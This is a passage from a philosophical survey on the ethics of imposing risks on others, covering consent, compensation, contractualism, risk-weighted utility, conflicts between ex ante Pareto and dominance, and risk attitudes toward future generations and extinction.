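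McCarthy prefers to say that every risk, however small, infringes a right, and that people may infringe a right when they have strong enough reasons. For example, someone who will otherwise die may take a drug from another person's stockpile without asking. On this view, the river is worse than the pond because it involves a million infringements. But then wanting toast must be a strong enough reason to infringe the neighbours' rights, which makes those rights seem very weak.

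McCarthy distinguishes making toast from playing roulette by A's intentions. Smith replies with a case in which A's toaster is broken and someone offers him a slice of toast if he will play roulette on B with the 100,000 revolvers. A only wants toast, but his action is hardly better than if he had wanted to endanger B.

Nozick considers compensation as a solution. A society could permit a risky act if the agent compensates everyone he actually harms, or if he compensates everyone he endangers, whether or not they are harmed. The first scheme is much easier to run, but it can't compensate people who die. Nozick suggests that the agent could owe money to a victim's estate, and that people could sell the right to this payment while they are alive, so that they get some benefit from it. He also thinks that people who prohibit a risky act sometimes owe compensation. If we forbid someone with epilepsy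 to drive, we deprive him of something that matters in nearly everyone's life, and we should compensate him for the disadvantage. But we owe nothing to someone we stop from playing Russian roulette on us or from using an unusually dangerous manufacturing process.

Smith's own solution is to change how we measure risk. As well as asking how probable a harm is, we can ask how much explanation it would need. If A shot B with one of the 100,000 revolvers, nobody would wonder how it could have happened, because the bullet had to be in one of them. If B died in a fire after A made toast, there would have to be a faulty wire or a gas leak, and some reason why A didn't raise the alarm. Smith calls the shooting a normal outcome of what A did and the fire a highly abnormal one. He proposes that we have a right that others not act in ways that would make harm to us a normal, or nearly normal, outcome.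 A would violate this right however many revolvers were added, because the shooting would still be a normal outcome.

The proposal also handles many attempts to spread a risk across many people. If it would be normal for the chemical to harm someone downstream, it would be normal for it to harm some particular person, and that person can object. But suppose a high fence and penalties for trespassing deter people from approaching the river. Any poisoning would then need a special explanation, so the dumping may not violate the right even if there is a 63% chance that somebody will climb the fence and fall ill. Smith accepts this result, but it is hard to accept as a basis for safety policy, since foreseeable carelessness kills many people. Smith allows that we might also have a right against highly probable harm, but that right wouldn't help here, because each person's own chance of harm is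 only one in a million. In *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk*, Smith (2026) answers other critics who object that risks add up, partly by reinterpreting what it means for a risk to be maximal.

### Actual, tacit and hypothetical consent

These repairs try to identify risks that don't need consent. Another approach is to accept weaker kinds of consent than an explicit yes.

Explicit consent can justify the greatest risks. When a well-informed volunteer joins a dangerous HIV trial, nobody has to decide whether his attitude to risk is reasonable or close to the average. His consent can justify a much greater risk to him than researchers could otherwise impose. But it covers only risks to himself, so it couldn't justify an experiment that might start an epidemic.

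Tacit consent is consent given through conduct. John Locke thought that even travelling freely on a country's highways counts as agreeing to obey its government, and one might also say that road users accept the ordinary dangers of traffic. Inferring consent in this way seems right for someone who takes a well-paid job on an oil rig, knowing the dangers and having other jobs to choose from, but wrong for someone who goes on living where she was born. David Hume compared such a person to a man who was carried aboard a ship in his sleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea.

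Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses a case from Rahul Kumar. Jeb, an Amish farmer who doesn't fly, loses an arm when debris from a passing plane hits him in his field. Nothing Jeb did seems to count as accepting the risk, except perhaps farming under a flight path.

Hypothetical consent is the agreement that people would give under suitable conditions. It helps when nobody can ask the person affected, as with an unconscious patient whose brother must choose her treatment. It is a much weaker justification for imposing a risk on someone who is awake and says no. Hansson adds that we can't work out what people would agree to without first deciding how they would handle risk, a question on which Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed. If we give everyone the same decision rule, Hansson argues, the rule already determines what they would agree to, so their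 agreement adds little.

### Exchanging risks fairly

Hansson proposes that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, but that a fair exchange can override it. Others may expose someone to a risk if they do so within an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Traffic can meet this condition. Drivers endanger one another and pedestrians, but pedestrians also use cars, buses and ambulances, and nearly everyone is better off in a town with traffic than in one without it. No individual can veto such an arrangement. If A plays Russian roulette on B, this fails the condition however many revolvers A uses, because B gains nothing from a practice that includes it.

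The legal philosopher Charles Fried had earlier suggested that people would agree to let each other impose normal risks of death, since everyone would gain the same freedom. Nozick objected that a child who dies from such a risk never gets a comparable benefit, even though the children who survive will be able to impose similar risks when they grow up. Hansson could answer that children also benefit from traffic as passengers and patients, but this answer won't work for every practice.

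The exchange is most clearly unfair when one group bears the risk and another gets the benefit. Hansson's example is a polluting factory whose economic benefits to Sweden as a whole outweigh its health risks. The neighbours bear all of those risks but receive a much smaller share of the benefits. The factory passes an ordinary risk-benefit analysis, which compares only the totals. On the exchange view, the neighbours can object until the owners cut the pollution or share more of the gains. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson 2018) turns this concern into a procedure in which an analyst lists who bears the risk, who benefits and who decides, and then looks for troubling combinations. In the factory case, the neighbours bear a risk they didn't choose, while the owners may decide and profit without being exposed to it.

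The owners could reply that the neighbours benefit from Swedish industry in general, and that other towns put up with other factories. If we define the system broadly enough, nearly any risk becomes part of something that benefits the people exposed to it. If we define it as air travel alone, Jeb, who could buy a ticket but doesn't want one, gets nothing back. If unwanted benefits count, a company could justify any risk by giving its neighbours goods they have no use for, but if they don't count, people with unusual tastes come close to having the veto that Hansson wanted to avoid.

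People can disagree about whether an exchange is to their advantage even when everyone bears the same risk and gets the same benefit. In the earlier reactor example, the most cautious fifth of the population would refuse a reactor that everyone else wants. If advantage in Hansson's condition is judged by each person's own attitude to risk, that fifth can block the reactor. If it is judged by average outcomes, they have no complaint, but only because the government has judged their interests as if they were risk-neutral.

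### Prospects or results?

Contractualists, whose view Scharding would repair with an average attitude to risk, also insist that each person be able to accept what others do to her. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon allows only individuals to object to a principle, and says that no one can reasonably reject it if every alternative would burden someone else much more. We therefore may not kill Bob to spare ten million people a slight discomfort, because his objection is stronger than any one of theirs and their objections cannot be combined. Steuwer (2021) explains in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* that utilitarians seem to treat everyone's benefits and burdens as if they belonged to one being.

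Contractualists disagree about when to measure the burdens of a risky act. Aaron James and Johann Frick judge a principle by each person's prospects beforehand, a view known as *ex ante* contractualism. They discount a possible harm by its improbability, so someone with a one-in-a-million chance of losing an arm has only a slight objection. *Ex post* contractualists such as Sophia Reibetanz judge a principle by the harm that will foreseeably result. If ten million people live under flight paths and each has a one-in-a-million chance of losing an arm, we can expect about ten of them to lose one. On the ex post view, these future victims already have an undiscounted objection, although nobody can yet identify them.

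Suppose a disease will kill 1% of a million children. A vaccine would prevent the disease but kill one child in 100,000. It would reduce each child's chance of dying from 1% to 0.001%, so no child's prospects give her a reason to object, even though the vaccine will probably kill about ten. Now suppose researchers could instead protect all the other children by performing a fatal experiment on one child they have already chosen. Fewer children would die than with the vaccine, but her chance of dying would rise from 1% to 100%. Without the experiment, no other child would face more than a 1% chance of death, so she has by far the strongest objection. The ex ante view therefore permits the vaccine and forbids the experiment, which seems right.

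An ex post contractualist finds it harder to tell the vaccine and the experiment apart. Some child dies whatever we do, so nobody's burden is greater than anyone else's. Endörfer thinks that the number of deaths can break such a tie. This permits the vaccine, which kills ten children where the disease would kill 10,000, but by the same reasoning the experiment is even better. The ex post contractualist can still forbid the experiment, because contractualists also recognise objections to how someone is treated, for instance when others threaten her autonomy, but those objections don't come from judging principles by their results.

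The ex ante view seems to permit killing the child if the researchers choose her by lot. Before the draw, every child has a one-in-a-million chance of being the victim and is otherwise safe, which is a better prospect than the vaccine offers. Frick replies that a plan must be justifiable at each stage. After the draw, the researchers would have to kill a particular child, and they couldn't justify that to her. The vaccine involves no such stage as long as nobody can tell in advance which children it will kill.

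The verdict therefore depends on what people know. Suppose the vaccine kills only children with a hidden allergy. If a cheap blood test could identify them, an ex ante contractualist can require it, since testing improves every child's prospects. If there is no test, the contractualist must decide what an allergic child's prospects are. The child is very likely to survive the vaccine given what the doctors know, but certain to die given the facts about her body. It seems odd that other people's ignorance should weaken her objection.

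Judging by prospects can also lead to more deaths. In another of Hansson's examples, a factory manager can send the only qualified repairman to stop a gas leak, with a 90% chance that he dies, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. The repairman has by far the strongest objection beforehand, so the ex ante view favours releasing the gas, although this will kill about ten people on average. Hansson thinks a rational decision-maker could protect the repairman out of fairness. Ten deaths seem a lot to accept for the sake of fairness to one man, and the manager should at least ask him whether he is willing to go.

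In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes that contractualists count both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live under. This would give weight to both the repairman's fear and the neighbours' deaths, but contractualists would need a way to compare them.

### Can compensation justify the risk?

Critics of ex post contractualism, such as Elizabeth Ashford, object that it forbids too much. Any practice as widespread as air travel will foreseeably injure somebody, and that injury will usually be worse than a passenger's loss of a flight. Endörfer replies that compensation removes much of the problem. If the injured person is fully compensated, their burden is no longer the greatest, and would-be passengers have a stronger objection to banning air travel than that person has to allowing it.

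Endörfer then argues that ex ante contractualists can't explain why Jeb should get this compensation. Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for the loss of his arm. One policy pays this sum to anyone injured by debris. Another pays 50 cents to each of the ten million people under the flight paths and nothing more to the victims. Both cost about $5 million on average, and both are worth 50 cents to each person at risk. If the second policy paid slightly more, a risk-neutral person would prefer it. But it would be callous to tell Jeb after his accident that the 50 cents he received earlier was his compensation.

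An ex ante contractualist might answer that people are risk-averse and would insist on full compensation. Endörfer thinks a slightly larger payment would still persuade them. A person with $r(p) = p^{2.5}$, who regards the injury as equivalent to losing $500,000, would give up the guarantee of full compensation for any payment above $1.25. At that price the second policy would cost $12.5 million, but the extra cost to each passenger would be tiny, and contractualists don't add up tiny burdens across people.

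Frick's requirement that a plan be justifiable at each stage suggests a better answer. Once Jeb lies injured in his field, his neighbours and the airline face a new decision, and his need is no longer a remote possibility. An ex ante contractualist could require them to help him generously, at least if Jeb never agreed to give up later claims. Endörfer considers a similar answer based on a duty to aid, but objects that if the aid is as generous as full compensation, ex post contractualists can permit air travel too, and the ex ante view loses its main advantage. This may be true, but an ex ante contractualist who gives up that advantage is no longer callous.

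Payment doesn't make every risk permissible on either view. Endörfer imagines a rule that lets anyone fire once at a stranger's legs, using a revolver with bullets in five of its six chambers, as long as the shooter pays for any injury. The stranger could reject this rule however large the payment, because of what it allows people to do to him.

If the debris kills Jeb, nobody can compensate him, and the two views again have different implications. An ex post contractualist can permit a practice that will foreseeably kill someone only if a ban would kill more people or there is some other special justification. James's example of ambulances meets this condition, since letting them ignore traffic rules presumably saves more lives than it takes. Air travel probably doesn't meet it. Endörfer accepts that perhaps we shouldn't route planes over people's homes, or permit a building project if we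 expect a worker to die on it.

### Risks that would kill everyone together

Endörfer treats a harm as foreseeable when it is nearly certain that at least one person will suffer it. Suppose two technologies each give every one of the world's roughly 8 billion people a one-in-a-million chance of dying. The first kills people independently, so about 8,000 will die. Its future victims have a full-strength objection, which rules the technology out unless it also saves many lives. The second will kill either everyone or no one. Its harm isn't foreseeable, because the chance that it kills anyone is only one in a million. Even a 1% chance of killing everyone wouldn't make the harm foreseeable. Endörfer leaves open how much to discount harms that fall below the threshold, so a view that seemed too strict about falling debris doesn't clearly forbid a serious risk of extinction.

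Each person's chance of dying is the same with both technologies, so the ex ante view and the threshold view don't distinguish between them on that basis. An ex ante contractualist could still say that each person has a stronger objection to the second, because it might also kill her children and destroy everything she has worked for. But the contractualist couldn't add up these losses across people.

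On Smith's account, we need to know whether a disaster would require a special explanation. Long experience tells us what normally happens with toasters and planes, but we have no such record for a new technology. If its designers can't point to anything that would prevent a disaster, the technology resembles the bullet in one of the 100,000 revolvers, and a low probability of disaster doesn't make it permissible. If several safeguards would all have to fail, it resembles the fenced river and may be compatible with Smith's right, even if such a failure is fairly likely.

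Compensation afterwards is impossible, because a disaster would leave no one to pay or be paid. Nozick's market in rights to posthumous compensation fails too, because nobody would buy a right to a payment due only when everyone is dead. A company could only pay people in advance for bearing the risk. At $10 for each one-in-a-million chance of death, a 1-in-1,000 risk would cost $10,000 per person, or about $80 trillion for the whole world. Endörfer also considers this kind of payment callous in Jeb's case.

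Hansson's exchange view provides a weaker objection to a risk of killing everyone than one might expect, because the people who impose it, including AI developers, would die too. But sharing a danger isn't the same as exchanging risks. Drivers endanger each other as they pursue their own plans, whereas only a few organisations could ever endanger everyone, and they may get much of the benefit. A would have no right to play Russian roulette with a device that would kill both himself and B unless B agreed.

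Nobody could get actual consent from the whole world, and infants couldn't give it. A company can't exclude unwilling people from a risk of extinction the way researchers can exclude them from a medical trial, and no one can avoid the risk by moving away. That leaves hypothetical consent, which depends on how cautious we imagine people to be. Even someone with Buchak's cautious default attitude to risk would accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction in return for little more than a month of extra life. Many real people would refuse that offer, and an imaginary person's acceptance doesn't amount to their consent.

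## When respecting each person's attitude makes the group worse off

The members of a small group sometimes all prefer the same option. An official who chooses it for them satisfies ex ante Pareto and seems to have the best possible justification. But Simon Blessenohl showed in 2020 that her choice may violate statewise dominance, meaning that another option would turn out better whatever happened.

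In an example from Mogensen, Afryea and Beom-seok can each have 5 units of welfare for certain, or an official can flip a coin to decide which of them gets 11 and which gets 0. Both have the risk function $r(p) = p^2$, so each values the flip at 0.25 × 11 = 2.75 and prefers the certain 5. But their total welfare is 10 without the flip and 11 with it, however the coin lands.

The official's choice depends on the order in which she does the sums. If she adds up welfare within each outcome and then applies the shared risk function to the totals, she flips the coin, because the total is certain to be 11. If she first works out what the flip is worth to each person and then adds up, the flip is worth 5.5 and the safe option 10, so she chooses the safe option. The loss can be large, because both people would still refuse the flip if the safe option gave them only 3 each, a total of 6 instead of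 11.

Public policies can have the same structure when individual risks average out over a population. Suppose a treatment would kill 1,000 of a million people at random, each of whom would lose 40 years of life, and give everyone else 20 extra days. If everyone has $r(p) = p^{2.5}$, each person would want more than 36 extra days to accept this risk, so all million would refuse the treatment, even though it is certain to add about 14,700 years of life in total.

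Many people will side with the million, and they can do so without rejecting dominance. Someone who gives priority to the worse off can deny that 11 and 0 is a better result than 5 and 5. For example, Buchak's weighted-rank rule with $I(p) = p^2$ gives the unequal result a value of 2.75, which is also what the flip is worth to each person. So the conflict seems to be a problem only for utilitarians.

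### The same results with the names swapped

Blessenohl's result shows that the conflict is more general. It concerns people with different attitudes to risk and assumes little about how society should rank distributions. Suppose, for example, that Afryea still has $r(p) = p^2$ but Beom-seok is bold, with $r(p) = \sqrt{p}$. An official can give one of them 5 for certain and the other a coin flip between 10 and 0.

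| Plan | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Afryea gets the safe option | Afryea 5, Beom-seok 10 | Afryea 5, Beom-seok 0 |
| Beom-seok gets the safe option | Afryea 10, Beom-seok 5 | Afryea 0, Beom-seok 5 |

The gamble is worth 2.5 to Afryea and about 7.1 to Beom-seok, so both want Afryea to have the safe option. But however the coin lands, the two plans lead to the same welfare levels and differ only in who gets which, and an impartial official shouldn't care about that difference.

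Suppose that the second plan also gives each of them 1 extra unit. Both still prefer the first plan, because Afryea values her share of the second at only 3.5 and Beom-seok values his at 6. But if the coin lands heads, the second plan now leads to 11 and 6, compared with 10 and 5 under the first. If the coin lands tails, the second plan leads to 6 and 1, compared with 5 and 0. Utilitarians, prioritarians and egalitarians can all agree that the second plan's results are better.

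Nebel shows that the conflict can arise even when everyone has the same attitude. Mogensen illustrates this with two people who both have the preferences that Allais described. An official draws one of 100 tickets, and the table lists Afryea's prize first and Beom-seok's second:

| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | $1m, $0 | $5m, $1m | $0, $1m |
| F | $1m, $0 | $1m, $5m | $1m, $0 |

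F gives Afryea $1 million for certain and Beom-seok a 10% chance of $5 million, so both prefer it to E. With the risk function and utilities used for Allais's case in the first section, F scores 0.0099 more than E for Afryea and 0.0079 more for Beom-seok. But the two gambles have the same results on tickets 1 to 89, and on the other eleven they differ only in who gets which amount. If E also gave each person a bonus of 0.005 units, both would still prefer F, even though E would then have a better result on every ticket.

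Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, points out that replacing Buchak's theory of risk with expected utility theory isn't enough to avoid the problem, because people who follow expected utility theory can still be cautious about their own welfare. For instance, if each person's utility were the square root of their welfare, each would again find the original coin flip only as good as 2.75 units for certain.

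### Trouble behind the veil

Nebel uses the conflict against Buchak's argument from choice behind a veil of ignorance. When a policy's results are uncertain, a person behind the veil doesn't know who she is or what the policy will do. Nebel argues that she would treat both kinds of uncertainty alike. In one of his cases, two people, Cat and Dan, face three options whose results depend on an event with a 50% chance of happening. Everyone has the risk function $r(p) = p^2$.

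| Option | Heads (Cat, Dan) | Tails (Cat, Dan) | Value to Cat and to Dan | Value behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20, 20 | 50, 10 | 27.5 and 12.5 | 17.5 |
| Q | 10, 20 | 50, 20 | 20 and 20 | 17.5 |
| R | 46, 10 | 10, 46 | 19 and 19 | 19 |

The person behind the veil chooses R. This violates ex ante Pareto, because Cat and Dan both prefer Q to R. It also violates statewise dominance, because Buchak's own weighted-rank rule gives P a value of 20 and R a value of 19 however the coin lands. Both violations occur because the person behind the veil considers only four equally likely welfare levels and ignores which ones belong to the same person or the same outcome of the coin toss.

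This is a serious problem for Buchak, who wants an official's choices to be justifiable to each citizen. The official can hardly justify R to Cat and Dan if both would have chosen Q. Buchak could use the veil only to compare distributions whose results are known, but she would then need another rule for policies with uncertain results. A rule that ranks the possible results first and then allows for risk can reject an option that everyone prefers, while a rule that works out each person's prospects first can favour an option that is certain to lead to a worse distribution. This weakens Buchak's argument from her theory of risk to the weighted-rank rule, though Nebel doesn't think it refutes either of them.

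### Overriding a unanimous preference

Pettigrew is willing to give up ex ante Pareto. According to Mogensen, Pettigrew replies that anyone who aims to maximise total welfare should flip the original coin, because flipping it is certain to produce more welfare. This answer suits utilitarians, and it fits Pettigrew's proposal to average people's risk functions and apply the average to society as a whole.

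Mogensen argues that respect for people's attitudes to risk can't justify a rule that requires flipping the coin, though he doesn't claim that flipping it is wrong. His objection seems right. When every option has a certain total, the official's formula gives the same answer whatever Afryea's and Beom-seok's attitudes are, so including their attitudes does nothing for them. If Beom-seok ends up with 0, the official can tell him that the group gained, but she can't claim to have taken a risk that he would have taken for himself.

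### Accepting a result that is certain to be worse

An official can instead keep ex ante Pareto and give up dominance. This helps the deferential view and suits contractualists who judge a policy by each person's prospects beforehand. Mogensen argues that consequentialists can't do this. They think that only the goodness of outcomes determines what we ought to do, so they can't prefer an option when the alternative has a better outcome in every case.

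Nebel illustrates the problem with a test that we can apply to the two plans for Afryea and Beom-seok. Suppose someone has already flipped the coin and hidden the written result under a napkin. Without looking, the official chooses the plan that both people want. If she looked, she would choose the other plan, because its outcome is better whether the coin landed heads or tails. So to respect their preference, she must avoid free information, even though she already knows what it would lead her to do.

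The official can explain why she does not look at the coin. If she learned that it had landed heads, Afryea would want the plan that gives her 11 and Beom-seok would want the one that gives him 10, so they would no longer agree. People who buy insurance together likewise have to commit before they know who will make a claim. This makes her refusal less strange, but her justification depends heavily on everyone's ignorance.

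Cibinel explores a way to keep both principles by rejecting welfarism, the view that only people's welfare determines how good an outcome is. If both people prefer a coin flip between 10 and 0 to a certain 5 each, their willingness to take risks may make the unequal outcome better, while the equal outcome may be better if both are cautious. Such a theory can respect their preferences without choosing an outcome it regards as worse.

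But Cibinel proves that such theories have unattractive consequences too. Some value the same amount of welfare differently depending on the recipient's attitude to risk, even when no risk is involved. In one version, it is better to give 10 units of welfare to a risk-neutral person than to a cautious one, but better to give 2 units to the cautious one. Other theories rank one outcome above another even though everyone is equally well off in both. A rule that considers only whether people agreed to a gamble could rank a disaster for everyone above a good outcome for everyone, because they had all wanted to take the risk that led to the disaster.

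Giving people different priority wouldn't solve the problem with the Allais tickets either. Afryea and Beom-seok have the same attitude to risk in that case, so the official has no reason to treat their welfare differently, and swapping their names still makes no outcome better or worse.

### Using one attitude for everyone

The remaining option is to apply the same attitude to everyone, whatever their own attitudes. If that attitude is neutrality, the official assumes that the original coin flip is worth 5.5 to each person and flips the coin. A utilitarian then gets the same answer by adding up people's average welfare as by averaging their total welfare. This supports the health economists' practice of maximising average QALYs. It has no drawback if neutrality is the only rational attitude, as some philosophers believe, and avoiding the conflict counts in favour of their view.

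For everyone else, the official still overrides what Afryea and Beom-seok actually want. And neutrality solves the problem only if she gives no priority to the worse off. In another of Nebel's examples, Ann and Bob can either get 3 each or flip a coin, with the winner getting 8 and the loser 0. If they are risk-neutral, both prefer the flip, because its expected value is 4 for each. But a weighted-rank utilitarian who gives the worse-off person three quarters of the weight values either outcome of the flip at only 2, and so prefers 3 each.

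Ittay Nissan-Rozen and Jonathan Fiat favour caution instead. The blog post *What we together risk* (2021) discusses a simple form of their principle, in which someone choosing for two people who agree about values and probabilities must do what the more risk-averse one would do. Their own version also covers people who value the outcomes differently.

The post rejects this principle using cases much like Pettigrew's examples of the holiday and the nuclear power stations. In one, the bolder partner in a couple may decide that they will move from Bristol to Paris, which could disappoint the couple but not harm them. In the other, a country of five million may replace coal power with nuclear power although half a million people, who are more cautious, oppose it. The post also considers whether consent explains why the more cautious of two people should prevail when harm is possible, but it finds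 no other case in which a lack of consent stops mattering once enough people are in favour.

Even where it seems right to follow the most cautious person, a shared cautious attitude doesn't resolve the conflict by itself. Afryea and Beom-seok are equally cautious in the original coin-flip case, and their caution leads them to refuse the higher total. The official avoids that result only if she applies the cautious attitude to the group's total, which means overriding them both, as Pettigrew's rule does.

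### Is a cautious person worse off?

The economists Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020), in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, find a related conflict in judging how well off a single person is. The first of their three starting principles is that we should respect a person's own ranking of gambles. The second is that if one person is at least as well off as another whatever happens, she is at least as well off overall. The third is that when there is no risk, a person's attitude to risk shouldn't affect how well off we take her to be.

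These principles are inconsistent. Suppose a bold person finds a gamble exactly as good as a certain sum, while a cautious person prefers the certain sum. By the third principle, once the result of the gamble is known, both people are equally well off with the same amount of money. This is true of every possible result, so by the second principle they are equally well off with the gamble. They are also equally well off with the certain sum. Since the bold person is as well off with the gamble as with the certain sum, the cautious person must be too, which contradicts her preference for the certain sum.

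Fleurbaey and Zuber illustrate the problem with giving up the second principle using incomes that depend on two equally likely events. A cautious person will get 10,000 in the first event or 40,000 in the second, which she finds as good as a certain 22,500. A neutral person will get 9,000 or 37,000, which he finds as good as a certain 23,000. If we compare the certain amounts, the cautious person is worse off, although she will be richer than the neutral person in either event. By the same reasoning, a government might pay for lessons that make future people less cautious, even if the cost is certain to leave them poorer. It would want to cancel the programme as soon as it learned the outcome.

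They therefore prefer to give up one of the other two principles. We could treat caution as a burden that makes a person worse off even when she faces no risk, or we could judge everyone's gambles by a common standard. A common standard again uses one attitude for everyone, but Fleurbaey and Zuber know of no theory for choosing a reasonable one. Cibinel gives a good reason to doubt the first proposal. If you care only about how well off someone is, you should be glad to learn that he is in less pain, and it shouldn't matter whether he is cautious or bold.

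Buchak might resist the puzzle by separating how good a gamble is for someone from how well off she ends up. On her account of the HIV trials, a person's attitude to risk helps determine which gambles are in her interest. It doesn't follow that a cautious volunteer who is cured is worse off than a bold one who is cured. But Buchak would then have to accept that a gamble can be worse for the cautious volunteer even though each outcome would leave her as well off as the bold one.

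### When everyone shares the same fate

Fleurbaey and Zuber also consider a weaker form of ex ante Pareto that applies only when everyone will be equally well off, whatever happens. The puzzle about one person still arises for a whole group of people with the same attitude. But if we hold people's attitudes fixed, this weaker principle never conflicts with dominance. When everyone is equally well off, an option that is better for the group in every case is also better for each member in every case, so they all prefer it.

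Suppose instead that the coin gave Afryea and Beom-seok either 11 each or 0 each. Each would still value the flip at 2.75 and refuse it, but refusing would no longer guarantee the group a lower total. An official who applied their shared risk function to the totals would also refuse the flip, valuing it at 5.5 compared with 10 without it.

If a technology will either kill everyone or benefit everyone equally, and all those affected would refuse the risk, an official can defer to them without choosing an option that is certain to be worse. The treatment that kills 1,000 people at random may offer each person the same prospects as this technology, but deferring to people who refuse it is certain to leave the population with fewer years of life. This defence of deference covers only people who will exist whatever the official chooses, and Mogensen doubts that we can say what a gamble is worth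 to someone whom it might prevent from existing.

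## Choosing for people who do not yet exist

People who will live a century from now can't tell us how much risk they accept, yet decisions about the climate or nuclear waste may affect them more than anyone alive today. In her climate essay, Buchak extends the Risk Principle to them. She argues that because we don't know their attitudes to risk, we should assume each of them has the most cautious reasonable one. She concludes that if a decision mainly affects a large group of future people, we should give worse consequences much more than proportional weight. She calls this the Future Risk-Avoidance Principle.

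### A cautious climate policy

Buchak illustrates the principle with two policies. The industrious policy allows any level of carbon emissions, and the precautionary policy limits them. The figures are only illustrative.

| Policy | Chance of 6-degree warming | Welfare with that warming | Welfare without noticeable warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrious | 5% | −1,000 for present people, −10,000 for future people | 500 for everyone |
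| Precautionary | 1% | −1,000 for present people, −10,000 for future people | 0 for everyone |

For a future person, the industrious policy averages −25 and the precautionary policy −100, so she prefers the industrious policy if she is risk-neutral. If her risk function is $r(p) = p^{2.5}$, the policies score about −764 and −248 respectively, and she strongly prefers precaution. Maximin ranks the policies equally because the worst case is the same under both.

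Present people would suffer much less from the warming, so they prefer the industrious policy even if they are very cautious. Buchak argues that future people's preferences can't count for less, because future people are at least as numerous and have more at stake, but she doesn't offer a formula for combining the two groups' preferences. The figures support her if we simply add up the differences, since a cautious future person prefers precaution by about 516 units, while a neutral present person prefers the industrious policy by 435.

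The principle also limits what we must give up. The precautionary policy leaves everyone 500 units worse off if the severe warming doesn't happen. A future person with $r(p) = p^{2.5}$ would accept a loss of up to about 1,030 units, and a risk-neutral person up to about 424.

Buchak considers whether we can assume that future people will share our attitudes to risk. A small group can speak for a larger one if the larger group has authorised it or if it is a representative sample. Future people have not authorised anyone, and Buchak sees no good reason to think that they will resemble us. In this example, though, whether they resemble us hardly matters, because they would need to be only mildly cautious to prefer precaution, with a risk function whose exponent is above about 1.2.

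### Caution as a case for extinction

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) uses this kind of caution to argue against longtermism, the view that our most urgent priorities are to ensure a long future for humanity and to improve that future. He assumes total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by their total welfare, and applies his weighted average of people's risk functions. Most people seem to be cautious now, and he expects that to continue.

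In his model, a long happy future contains $10^{19}$ units of welfare and has a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening. An equally long miserable future contains $-10^{19}$ units and has a 1-in-10-million chance. Humanity may also have a middling future or die out within a century. A risk-neutral utilitarian should try to prevent extinction, because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. But with $r(p) = p^{1.5}$, the happy future gets a weight of about 3 in 100 million and the miserable one about 15 in 100 million. A utilitarian this cautious should prefer to make extinction more likely, since that makes the miserable future less likely.

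Pettigrew doesn't say what we should conclude, and he expects many readers to reject one of the assumptions. The practical conclusion also doesn't follow directly. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, point out that turning a possible miserable future into a good one would be better than replacing it with extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk. But Pettigrew's argument still challenges Buchak's principle, because it is strange for a rule meant to protect future people to count against their existence.

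### Respect is owed to individuals

Mogensen replies that respect for people's attitudes to risk can't support Pettigrew's argument. If we owe this respect to each person, we should work out what a gamble is worth to her, given her own attitude, and then add up the results. Pettigrew instead applies a cautious function to total welfare. The coin-flip case showed that this can override a preference that everyone affected shares. And nobody in Pettigrew's futures faces a gamble over $10^{19}$ units of welfare, since each person has only her own life at stake.

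Pettigrew's defence in *Utilitarianism and risk* is that utilitarians mainly have to justify their choice of risk function to the people affected. Mogensen answers that if promoting good outcomes is the only source of moral reasons, and it doesn't favour any particular function, then utilitarians have no moral reason to favour one. A requirement to use the affected people's attitudes has to come from a separate ideal of respect, which would also require us not to override their shared preferences. If this is right, only people who reject consequentialism can use respect for attitudes to reach Pettigrew's conclusion, although he aimed the argument at utilitarians.

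Adding up each person's own evaluation doesn't work for the distant future either. To calculate what a gamble is worth to someone, we need to know how well off she would be in every outcome. A person who exists in only some outcomes has no level of welfare in the others, so Mogensen argues that the gamble has no defined value for her and the sum is undefined. Nearly everyone who might live in the distant future would exist in only some outcomes, because who is born depends on who meets whom and when they conceive.

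Buchak faces this problem too. Her climate example treats future people as a fixed group facing two policies, but a large change in energy use would also change who is born. A risk-neutral utilitarian avoids the problem by averaging total welfare across outcomes, without asking what the gamble is worth to any particular person.

### A repair that penalises an extra good life

The obvious repair is to ask what a gamble is worth to people *given that they exist*. For each population that might exist, we work out what the gamble is worth to each member if that population exists, and add up these values. We then apply the risk function to the sums. With a fixed population, this is the same as adding up everyone's own evaluations.

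Mogensen tests the repair on an example he credits to Timothy Luke Williamson. Three states are equally likely, and everyone has the risk function $r(p) = p^2$. Afryea will certainly exist, but Beom-seok and Csaba may not.

| Person | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | doesn't exist | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba | 0 | 0 | doesn't exist in gamble G; 1 in gamble H |

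The only difference between the two gambles is that in state 3 of H, Csaba exists and has a life worth living. It would be odd to prefer G out of concern for what we can justify to each person.

In G, each state has a different population. Once we know who exists, we also know how well off they are, so the sums are simply 4, 10 and 10:

$$G = 4 + \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 (10 - 4) \approx 6.67$$

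In H, states 2 and 3 have the same population, so the repair combines them into a single event with a chance of 2/3. Given this event, Afryea has an even chance of 10 or 0, which is worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 to her, and the same is true of Beom-seok. Csaba has an even chance of 0 or 1, which is worth 0.25. These add up to 5.25, so:

$$H = 4 + \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 (5.25 - 4) \approx 4.56$$

The repair therefore ranks H below G only because H adds a life worth living. H would match G only if Csaba's life in state 3 were worth 20, twice as much as the best life in the table.

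This happens because Csaba's existence puts states 2 and 3 into the same group. Afryea and Beom-seok have the same prospects in both gambles, but the repair counts the uncertainty about which of them gets 10 as a risk to each of them in H but not in G. Under expected utility theory, G is worth 8 and H about 8.33 however the states are grouped. REU gives different answers for different groupings, so we have to calculate it from the final outcomes.

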